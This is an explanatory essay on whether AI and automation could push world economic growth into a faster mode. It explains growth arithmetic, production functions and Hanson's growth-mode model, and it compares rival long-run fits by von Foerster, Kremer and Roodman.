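# Could automation move the economy into a faster mode of growth?

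## Growth rates, growth modes and the terms of the question

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. World output now doubles in about two decades. Because growth has sped up before, some economists and AI researchers ask whether machines able to do most human work would speed it up again, and by how much. Others expect a modest gain, or none that lasts. Following the dispute requires some arithmetic and half a dozen terms from economics.

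### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Real output is the value of what an economy produces, adjusted for changes in prices. If a bakery sells 100 loaves at $2 each one year and 100 loaves at $3 each the next, its revenue rises by half but its real output stays the same. Gross world product (GWP) is the combined real output of all countries in a year. Output per person is a better indicator of living standards than total output.

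Total output can grow while output per person hardly changes. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) points out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that for most of history, new productive abilities mainly led to larger populations living near subsistence.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) put GWP at $74 trillion in 2019, twice its 2000 level. Doubling in 19 years takes average growth of about 3.7% a year, which matches the International Monetary Fund (IMF) average for 2000–2019 in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth*. Growth has been a little slower since, with the world economy growing 3.5% in 2025 and the IMF forecasting 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

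Only part of world economic growth comes from the richest countries getting richer. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) estimates that output per person at the frontier (the countries with the most advanced technology) has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. The rest of world growth comes from population growth and poorer countries catching up.

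Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. An economy growing at a rate g multiplies its output by (1 + g) every year, so after t years it produces (1 + g)^t times what it did at the start. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate, which gives about 23 years at 3%. If output rises 30% from one year to the next, the continuous rate is about 26% and the doubling time is 2.6 years.

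A tenfold difference in annual growth rate can become a more than 300-fold difference in output over 25 years. Growth of 3% a year multiplies output by 2.1 over that period, while growth of 30% a year multiplies it by about 706. An economy that starts at $74 trillion would reach about $155 trillion at the slower rate and about $52,000 trillion at the faster one.

Hanson estimates that output doubled roughly every 230,000 years in foraging economies and every 900 years in farming economies, and that it was doubling roughly every 15 years in the industrial economy when he was writing. These doubling times equal growth of about 0.0003%, 0.08% and 4.7% a year. He calls each of these periods a growth mode, meaning a long stretch in which output grows at a roughly constant percentage rate until the rate shifts.

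### Three ways output could rise

People who say that AI will "boost growth" may mean any of three things. A level effect raises output once, leaving the economy larger than it would have been but growing no faster afterward. A growth effect permanently raises the percentage growth rate. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as output rises.

Level effects are easy to mistake for growth effects because they usually arrive over several years. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), IMF head Kristalina Georgieva suggests that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. If growth then fell back to its old rate, the economy would remain about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been. If the extra half point were permanent, the gap would widen every year.

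The table below follows an economy that starts with output of 100 and growth of 3% a year, compounding continuously. In the hyperbolic row the growth rate is proportional to output, so it is 3% when output is 100, 6% when output is 200 and 30% when output is 1,000.

| Path | Output in year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Growth rate in year 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change: 3% throughout | 135 | 182 | 246 | 3% |
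| Level effect: 3.5% for ten years, then 3% | 142 | 192 | 259 | 3% |
| Growth effect: 3.5% for good | 142 | 201 | 286 | 3.5% |
| Hyperbolic: rate rises with output | 143 | 250 | 1,000 | 30% |

After ten years, output on the three altered paths is within 1% of one another, so a single decade of output could fit either a small lasting gain or the early part of a runaway acceleration. The growth rate is more informative, since it reaches 4.3% by year 10 on the hyperbolic path, but ordinary booms and recessions also move it by that much.

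The hyperbolic equation here is output = 100 / (1 − 0.03t), which reaches infinity shortly after year 33. No real economy can do that, so the equation must stop holding before then, perhaps because of a shortage of some input or a physical limit. Growth could still accelerate a great deal first. The growth rate might climb for some decades and then settle at a new constant, which would be a new growth mode in Hanson's sense. An economy could also move to a faster constant rate without a hyperbolic phase.

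Many researchers use a threshold of 30% a year to distinguish a dramatic acceleration in growth from an ordinary one. Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above that figure. *Explosive Growth from AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the same threshold and describes it as a tenfold increase on growth in today's frontier economies. One attraction of this threshold is that growth has risen tenfold before. In the historical series that Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

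The 30% threshold is a convention with no special significance in economic theory. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used a range of 20–30% for much the same idea. Steady growth of 15% a year would fall well short of "explosive" but would still double world output every five years, far faster than anything on record. A forecaster can therefore reject explosive growth and still expect a new growth mode.

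### How economists describe production

A production function is a rule that gives the output an economy gets from its inputs. A bakery's production function gives the number of loaves it can bake with a given number of ovens and bakers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics starts its productivity estimates from the form Q = A × f(K, L), where Q is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour and A is the current level of technology.

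A common version is the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = A × K^θ × L^(1−θ), where Y is output and θ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose θ is one third. Doubling both ovens and bakers doubles the number of loaves, but doubling the ovens alone raises it by only 26%, because the same bakers have to tend twice as many ovens. Starting from one oven, the first 26% increase takes one more oven, the next takes two more, and the one after that takes four more. Because of these diminishing returns to capital, adding machines cannot by itself keep growth going in the standard models.

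Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain. A baker who rearranges the kitchen so that nobody waits for an oven gets more loaves from the same staff and equipment, which raises TFP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) that output in US private business outside farming grew 2.6% that year. Capital grew 2.7% and labour 1.1%, for a combined increase in inputs of 1.7%. After rounding, that leaves TFP growth of 0.8%. This remainder also reflects economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources to more productive uses, so a rise in TFP is weak evidence about any particular technology.

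An accumulable input is one that people can increase by spending output on it. The bakery can put this year's profits into another oven, which bakes more bread and helps to pay for the next. A rich country cannot turn higher income into more workers, because richer families have not been having more children. Epoch AI argues that labour is probably the only major input that cannot grow in line with the economy, and that this is partly why fast growth is unlikely without automation. If machines could do people's work, labour would become accumulable too, because output could be spent on building more machines.

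How much difference this makes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs firms use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below one, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output. For example, a taxi firm that buys a second car without hiring a second driver carries no more passengers. When the elasticity is above one, the inputs are substitutes, as when a restaurant with a good dishwashing machine can serve more meals without hiring anyone else to wash plates.

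The elasticity also determines how income is divided between workers and the owners of machines. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, wages rose 10% and machines per worker only 5%, so workers' income rose relative to the owners'. With an elasticity of 2, firms would have increased machines per worker by 20%, and workers' relative income would have fallen. With an elasticity of exactly one, the Cobb-Douglas case, each group's share of income never changes.

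### The regularities that a new mode would break

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed "stylized facts", broad regularities that any theory of growth in industrial economies should explain. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, reduces the Kaldor facts to the two that matter most here. Output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, is also roughly constant.

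Trammell and Korinek start from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is at present no greater than one, making the two complements or at best a borderline case. Capital accumulates as output grows and labour does not, so labour is the scarce input, and the most profitable technology to develop is the kind that makes each worker more effective. In developed economies that technology has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Capital, effective labour and output then all grow at the same pace, and the shares of income going to capital and labour stay constant. If machines became close substitutes for workers, the supply of labour would no longer limit output. Under almost any standard assumptions, Trammell and Korinek conclude, growth would accelerate sharply and the labour share would fall towards zero.

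Kaldor gave no systematic data for his list. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, checked it against postwar American and British data and found that constant trends are still a reasonable first description. But they also found that growth in output per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s. The British labour share fell in the 1970s and 1980s and then returned to its usual level of about two-thirds, but the American share has declined since 1990.

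The American labour share has continued to fall. On a measure covering business outside farming, it was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7%, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). One of the two regularities was therefore already weakening in the United States while the growth rate was flat or falling. For this reason, the distinctive sign of a faster mode would be a shrinking labour share together with sustained faster growth, rather than a shrinking share alone.

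Constant growth is also fairly recent. A newer list of facts about growth by the economists Charles Jones and Paul Romer, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, includes the acceleration of population and output per person over thousands of years. Growth looks steady over the past 150 years but accelerating over the past 10,000, and much of the disagreement about future growth is over which period deserves more weight.

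### The case for slower growth

Many economists worry about stagnation instead. As populations age, there are fewer workers for each resident, which holds back output per person. Population growth also tends to fall as countries become rich, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* treats this as a reason to expect a slowdown unless machines can replace human labour. Fewer people eventually means fewer researchers, while new ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Davidson notes that over about 80 years the number of researchers grew exponentially while output per person grew at a constant rate, and he therefore considers stagnation highly plausible. Slow productivity growth also supported the pessimists' case for a long time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts growth in US output per hour at 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, against 2.2% since 1947. That part of their case has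 weakened, at least for the United States, where the rate since late 2019 has been 2.3%.

### What evidence could settle the matter

Statistical fits to very long growth histories can show whether past accelerations followed a pattern in size and timing. However, they use only a handful of transitions and rough estimates of ancient output, and a good fit does not identify what caused an acceleration. The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case for studying causes. Electricity, computers and industrial robots can be compared with it, since each could show whether an important technology is enough by itself to raise the growth rate.

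Economists can use growth theory to identify that something by working out which conditions, such as a high elasticity of substitution or machines that do research, would produce each of the three outcomes. The theory cannot show whether those conditions will hold. Calibrated projections replace the algebra with measured or assumed numbers to give a growth rate for a particular decade, but the results depend heavily on guesses about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon. Current statistics could show whether growth is already accelerating, while interest rates and share prices could show whether investors expect it to.

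## Hanson's model of history as a sequence of growth modes

The idea of growth modes comes from a short working paper that Hanson wrote in 1998 and revised repeatedly over the next two years. Other writers had described history as a few long eras separated by revolutions, and economists had modeled single revolutions. Hanson fitted one formula to the whole sequence, then used the regularities he found to estimate when another mode might begin and how fast the economy would grow in it. His numbers differ between versions, and those below come from the May 2000 version unless otherwise noted.

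### Two million years in 54 points

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population. At low incomes, population growth seems to rise roughly linearly with income per person. De Long used that relation to estimate income per person, then multiplied by population to get world output. His series ran from one million BC to 2000 AD.

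For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long used three population figures that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson replaced them with two estimates from later research that drew on genetic evidence: about 10,000 people around two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 points and expresses world output as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

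Nearly all of those points fall in the last 12,000 years. For the hunting era, which makes up more than 99% of the period, the only data are the two new estimates and a figure of about four million people around 10,000 BC. These three points lie close to an exponential curve, with population doubling about every 220,000 years before the middle date and every 250,000 years after it. But three points are too few to rule out long stagnations or repeated crashes between them. The geneticists whom Hanson followed said only that they could not reject exponential growth.

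The later population figures are rough too. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six datasets and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work". In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman explains that he starts his series at 10,000 BC partly because earlier numbers are especially conjectural.

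### The two fits

Hanson first modelled world output as a sum of exponential terms, one for each mode. The slowest-growing term is the largest at the beginning, but a faster term that starts far smaller eventually overtakes it. He chose the sizes and growth rates that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that a 10% error counts equally in 5000 BC and in 1950.

Four terms gave an average error of 1.8%, and three gave a visibly worse fit. The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The four terms had doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term, the largest from 1730 to 1903, matches no obvious era. Hanson suspected it appeared only because a plain sum cannot make the transition from farming to industry slow enough.

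His second fit removes that term by changing how the modes combine. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. When a equals 1, total output is x + y. When a is very large, total output is the larger of x and y, and the economy switches abruptly from one growth rate to the other. As a falls towards zero, the switch becomes more gradual.

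The total growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. This weight is one half when the modes are equal in size, whatever the value of a. When a is small, the weight moves away from one half only slowly, even as y grows much larger than x.

The CES fit needs three modes instead of four, and its average error is slightly lower, at 1.7%. Both fits have eight adjustable numbers. The sum has four sizes and four growth rates, while the CES version has three of each plus two powers.

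| Mode | Doubling time | Overtook the previous mode | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth due to the mode | Power a on arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | | About 16 doublings of brain size | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | About 150 times | 8.9 doublings | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times | 7.6 doublings | 2.4 |
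| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 AD | About 140 times | More than 9.2 doublings by 2000 | 0.094 |

The first row shows the size of the largest animal brains over 550 million years, not economic growth. Hanson included it because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain.

The two powers describe very different transitions. On the fitted values, the weight on farming rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, roughly a hundredth of the time that output took to double under hunting. The weight on industry needs about 430 years for the same rise, from around 1800 to around 2230, which is almost half a farming doubling time. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology then improved farming. He therefore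 calls farming a substitute for hunting and industry a complement to farming. (His dividing line is a = 1. By the usual definition, a power of 0.094 is an elasticity of about 1.1, just on the substitutes' side.)

A simpler test also distinguishes the two transitions. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times that many years. The only cases are between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was too gradual to qualify.

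The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years looks odd, because world output has never doubled that quickly. Hal Finney, a regular on the futurist mailing lists where Hanson announced his drafts, questioned it in March 2000. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) replied that the world was still in the middle of the transition, when growth runs at only half its final rate. Finney also asked whether farming still produced more than industry, as the late crossover date seemed to imply. By May, Hanson had conceded that the modes' names could not be literal, because much of today's non-farming economy would have to belong to the "old" mode.

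### From past jumps to a forecast

To forecast the next transition, Hanson used two quantities: the factor by which growth speeds up at each transition, and the number of times output doubles before the next one. He assumed that the values for each mode are random draws from distributions that stay the same through history, so past values indicate what the next ones could be.

Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of the three speed-ups in the CES fit gives estimated doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast rate.

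Most of the forecast's precision comes from the choice of fit. In the sum of four exponentials, the 58-year term splits the transition from farming to industry into two smaller speed-ups, of about 15 and 4 times. That fit has a current doubling time of 15 years, so a next speed-up the size of one of the four past ones would reduce it to about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The same 54 data points are therefore compatible with a forecast doubling time of two weeks and with one of four years. Hanson preferred the CES fit.

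Hanson's dates for the next transition are even more scattered. If industry went through as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the CES fit would put the transition in 1976 or 1996, both past when he wrote. Using the 16 doublings of animal brains instead gives 2072. He also tried counting only the doublings that a mode completes after it becomes dominant, which gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. The sum fit gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

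Hanson's headline forecast became faster but less confident as he revised the paper. In June 1998, Hanson (1998) announced a wide range of doubling times in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and the September abstract, listed on his site in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, repeats it. The March 2000 abstract, which Hanson (2000) posted in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, narrowed the range to weeks. In May, the paper concluded that the world economy "will likely" see such a change within a century. By October, the abstract gave doubling times in days, but Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode. The summary of the revised paper, as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, replaces "will likely see" with "could see".

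Hanson later wrote two popular accounts of the model. In the first, an essay reposted by Finney (2004) as *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he adds the expansion of the universe as an even earlier mode. In the second, the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he starts from the observed 15-year doubling time and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times.

| Version | Next doubling time | When |
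| --- | --- | --- |
| June and September 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| March 2000 | Weeks | Within a century |
| May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks (CES fit) | Within a century |
| October 2000 | About two weeks or less | Within a century |
| 2004 essay | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years |
| 2008 article | A week to a month | Already overdue, or around 2075 |

The 2004 essay traces a possible transition year by year, using an illustrative starting date. World growth is 6% in 2040 and rises to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. The path assumes a transition as gradual, in CES terms, as the one to industry. It looks sudden because the length of a transition depends on the new mode's growth rate as well as on a. With a = 0.094, the weight on the new mode took centuries to rise when its doubling time was 6.3 years, but would take only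 about three years with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks.

### Why a faster mode would have to wait

If faster growth is possible, something must explain why people didn't achieve it earlier. The simplest explanation Hanson considers is that a mode cannot work until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. Farming may require a certain density of hunters, and industry a certain number of farmers. In a looser variant, people in a bigger economy make more attempts to discover a new mode, so they tend to succeed at around a certain scale.

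A new mode can also exist for a long time before it affects total growth. Many sectors grow much faster than the economy around them, but almost all slow down as the size of that economy limits them. Very rarely, one keeps its pace and transforms the rest of the economy. Suppose that a sector makes up 1% of an economy and doubles every year without slowing, while everything else doubles every 15 years. At first the sector adds less than one percentage point to total growth, but after about seven years it makes up half the economy.

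Hanson found some support for this picture in both transitions. Populations living on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming became dominant. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He inferred, "though only weakly", that networks of specialists exchanging knowledge may distinguish the industrial mode. But many other things also grew quickly after 1750, and he was looking for candidates whose doubling times matched the one he had already estimated.

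### Why machines are the leading candidate

The statistical fit does not identify the next mode. Hanson noted in 2000 that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades, and that some observers expected computers to replace most human labour. He later argued by elimination, using shares of spending. In the essay that Finney reposted, Hanson points out that the world spends little of its income on land and energy and about 70% on labour, so cheaper energy or new land in space could not change the growth rate much. The IEEE Spectrum article applies the same test to advanced nanotechnology, which would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, less than 10% of the American economy.

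The article gives three reasons why machines able to do most mental work would speed up growth. Factories could build them much faster than families can raise and educate workers, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of these machines would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A growing economy would also use more computers and spend more on improving them, so computing would progress faster. Hanson expected the first such machines to be simulations of scanned human brains, but the argument applies to any machines that can do the work. He developed the argument in a separate growth model.

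In the same year as his first paper on growth modes, however, Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that a technology must improve almost every form of capital at once to raise world growth quickly, because any input that lags behind becomes a bottleneck. Cheap computers, for example, still needed people who understood both computing and the business at hand, and training those people took years. He thought it unlikely that a single invention could move the economy into fast growth, and his trend estimates pointed to about 2150. Finney asked in 2004 how Hanson could reconcile the two positions. The argument about labour's share of spending is at least a partial answer, since people's work is an input to nearly everything. It holds only if machines replace this work so broadly that no slow human step remains.

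### How much the pattern can bear

The forecast's greatest weakness is its small number of cases. World output has gone through two transitions between modes, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The third speed-up in the CES fit compares the growth of animal brains with that of human numbers, and Hanson says they are not directly comparable. Without that comparison, the claim that speed-ups are all similar in size rests on two cases, 250-fold and 140-fold.

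Even the second number depends partly on the formula, because it uses the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world has yet to reach. Output doubled every 909 years under farming and most recently doubled in the 19 years to 2019, a 48-fold speed-up. If the next speed-up were between 48-fold and 250-fold, the doubling time would fall from 19 years to between about one month and five months. That is much longer than two weeks but still far shorter than 2.6 years, the threshold for explosive growth. A comparable jump would therefore be enormous, although its exact size depends heavily on the inputs.

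Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects to the equation itself because every term in a sum of exponentials is positive at every date. The equation therefore implies that the growth behind farming and industry was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, only too small to detect. The implication is strange even over shorter periods. An industrial sector worth $1 trillion in 1903 and doubling every 15 years would have been worth less than a millionth of a dollar in the year 1000.

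A threshold would remove the absurdity, since industry would not exist until the economy was large enough. But the formula Hanson fitted has no threshold, so its close match to the data is not evidence for one. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman adds that he has seen no simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes. He still thinks it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

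According to the same comment, Hanson reports how large his errors are but never specifies how they should behave if the model is right. Errors are usually assumed to be independent, but it isn't obvious that his are. He attributes the main ones to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which means that neighbouring points tend to miss in the same direction. Without an explicit model of the errors, an average error of 1.8% or 1.7% isn't enough to show how much better one formula is than another. Another participant argues that extra adjustable numbers also count against a formula, because any particular combination of eight values was less likely in advance than a combination of three or four. A third thinks that growth before industry may have been irregular, with a rough upper limit, rather than following a neat curve.

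If a mode with a doubling time of two weeks lasted for as many doublings as its predecessors, the next mode would arrive within months, and repeating the pattern would soon lead to infinite output. Roodman concludes that a model built from exponentials therefore predicts a singularity, as hyperbolic models do. Hanson (1999) had already argued in *Is lifespan following Moore's Law* that four past modes cannot justify projecting dozens more, though projecting "one or maybe two" was probably safe. In the May 2000 paper, he expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

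### The predictions against the record

Hanson checked his fits by repeating them with data only up to 1900. World output grew by a factor of 37 over the following century. The sum of exponentials predicted 35, and the CES form, his favourite, predicted 22. The CES fit gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years from the full data, but put the crossover in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that estimates of speed are more reliable than estimates of timing.

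The sum's result is impressive because its fastest-growing term was not yet the largest in 1900. But the industrial mode was well under way by then, whereas Hanson's forecast concerns a mode that nobody has observed. Applying his forecasting rule to 1700 is a closer parallel. The earlier speed-ups, by factors of about 150 and 250, would have cut farming's 909-year doubling time to between four and six years, while Hanson later observed 15 years. If farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, industry would have overtaken it around 3200. A forecaster using the rule would have correctly expected a huge acceleration, but would have overestimated its speed and dated it more than a thousand years too late.

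Growth since 2000 is an even fairer test, because Hanson could not have seen it. The sum fit implies that world output grew by a factor of 2.4 between 2000 and 2019, and the CES fit implies 2.7, but Roodman's figures show that it only doubled. Hanson and Roodman used different output series, which may explain part of the gap. The CES fit also implies that growth rose from about 3.7% in 1950 to 5.1% in 2003 and 5.7% in 2025. But Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article describes growth from 1950 to 2003 as relatively steady, and the actual figure for 2025 was 3.5%. Hanson's most precise forecasts depend on growth slowly approaching a six-year doubling time, and so far the evidence is against that.

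The next growth mode in Hanson's model has not appeared. In 1998 Finney summarised the first version as pointing to a two-year doubling time within the next few decades, and a year later he put the doubling time at one to two years. Hanson replied to both messages without correcting the figures. World output still takes about 20 years to double. That counts against the earliest of Hanson's dates for the new mode, but most of his dates fall between 2032 and 2162.

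In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson assumes that the transition to farming was as smooth as the transition to industry and infers that growth accelerated gradually from about 100,000 years ago. As support, he cites finds of unexpectedly early stone-tipped spears and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan. These finds fit badly with his own CES fit of May 2000, in which the transition to farming is abrupt and growth does not reach even twice its hunting rate until about 7900 BC. Spears and settlements are also poor measures of total output.

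Hanson has never claimed the trend is conclusive. In *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* (1998), he called it the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity, gave it "substantial credence", and said a theory of the next change would add a lot more confidence. An Overcoming Bias post describes the opening of the 2008 article as a bit too bold and quotes a more modest draft. Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, regards the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but notes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern.

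Hanson's later restatements keep the size of the jump but loosen the rest of the forecast. *Testing My Growth Model* predicts that the economy will double every month or faster "within a century or so", after a five-year transition. Another post on Overcoming Bias allows ten years for the transition and makes the forecast conditional on past patterns continuing. His earliest deadline, set in June 1998, falls around 2048. Even the slowest growth in that forecast, a doubling every four years, would require world growth to rise from about 3% a year to 19%.

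## Rival fits to long-run data: continuous acceleration and additive growth

Hanson's model divides history into long stretches of steady growth with jumps between them. Other researchers interpret much the same data as one continuous acceleration. More recent work uses the better data of the past few centuries and finds that productivity usually grows by equal amounts over equal periods, so its percentage growth rate falls.

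A single equation covers both of these alternatives, and ordinary exponential growth as well:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of a population or an economy, dy/dt is the amount it gains per year, s is a positive constant, and B measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. If B is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the rate rises with size and growth is hyperbolic. If B is −1, y gains the same amount every year, which is additive growth.

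To solve the equation when B is not zero, collect the y terms on one side and integrate:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

where y₀ is the starting size. If B is above zero, the right-hand side shrinks by the same amount each year until it reaches zero. For y^(−B) to be zero, y must be infinite. The wait is 1/(B × g), where g is the starting growth rate, so an economy growing at 3% a year with B at 0.5 would get there in about 67 years.

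Doubling times help explain why output becomes infinite in finite time when B is above zero. Suppose B is 1 and the first doubling takes 20 years. The economy is then twice as large and grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 10 years, then 5, then 2.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. With B at 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and the total is about 68 years. With B at zero, every doubling takes 20 years, so output never becomes infinite.

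### A curve that expired in November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this curve to human population in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science* in 1960. As Roodman recounts, they started by observing that exponential growth needs no contact between people. If two isolated villages each grow by 1% a year, so does their combined population. But people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up, so the growth rate may depend on how many people there are.

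Their data were 24 historical population estimates, according to Shendruk (2026), *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The best fit put population at 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − year)^0.99, which makes B almost exactly 1. The choice of day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

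The table compares the curve with the population series that Roodman later assembled. The last actual figure is from Gibbs.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | Just over 8 |

For three decades the curve forecast the total fairly well, though slightly low, and then it failed completely. The failure was visible earlier in the growth rate, which peaked in the 1960s although the curve required it to keep rising. The total took about another 25 years to fall below the curve.

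The curve's complete failure probably wouldn't have surprised von Foerster. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold population down, much as a thermostat holds down temperature. Still, the failure is a warning for anyone who extrapolates such a curve, because it came after a close fit to two thousand years of data and thirty years of decent forecasts.

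### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) gave the curve an economic explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He started from the fact that everyone can use the same idea at once. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, ten million people will produce ten times as many inventions as one million, and each invention can benefit all of them. Better technology lets the same land feed more people. In a poor farming economy, extra food means more surviving children, so population grows until income per person is back near subsistence. The larger population then produces ideas faster, and the process repeats.

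Let output be A × P^α × R^(1−α), where A is technology, P is population and R is a fixed amount of land. If output per person always returns to subsistence, P must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With land's exponent at one third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, then the growth rate of population is also proportional to population. That gives B = 1, the value that von Foerster's group had found without this theory.

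Kremer tested the idea on estimates of world population going back to one million BC, checking whether population grew faster in periods that began with more people. According to Roodman, Kremer estimated B at 1.22 for data up to 1960, with a standard error of 0.11. Another version of the test gave 1.03. The mechanism cannot be projected past 1960 without changes, because richer families began having fewer children.

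Kremer's second test compares separate regions instead of using world totals. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated groups of people who all lived by hunting and gathering. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have advanced furthest. They had by about 1500, when Eurasia and Africa together had the densest population and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming and cities, followed by Australia, where people still hunted and gathered, and then Tasmania, where tools were simpler still. The population of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

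This is good evidence that population size matters, and it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of world population in 5000 BC. But it is a single ranking of five cases, and large landmasses also differ from small ones in climate and in their supply of useful plants and animals. The ranking also doesn't give a value for B. Roodman considered fitting separate growth curves to the regions before 1500 but concluded that the data would not support it, because Eurasia dominates the world total and the figures for the Americas are too few and uncertain.

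### One history among many

Roodman applied the population equation to world output and added random variation. He dated his paper June 2020 but posted it on the preprint server arXiv only in 2026, so the forecast is older than it may look. Its data end in 2019.

Roodman's preferred series has 36 observations, beginning with output of $1.6 billion (in 1990 prices) in 10,000 BC and ending with $73.6 trillion. Population comes mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones and from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Income per person also comes from Maddison where he gives a figure. For 10,000 BC, Roodman assumes subsistence at $400 a year, and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The oldest observations count about a third as much as modern ones because they are less certain.

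The model describes how output Y changes from one instant to the next:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the feedback from size to growth. The second is steady decay, with δ below zero, as equipment wears out and people forget skills. The third is luck, where dW is one step of a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks. A shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so an early plague could postpone an industrial revolution by centuries. Kremer's method also predicted growth over each interval from the population at its start, but it then added a single random error, which left out how shocks within the interval build on one another.

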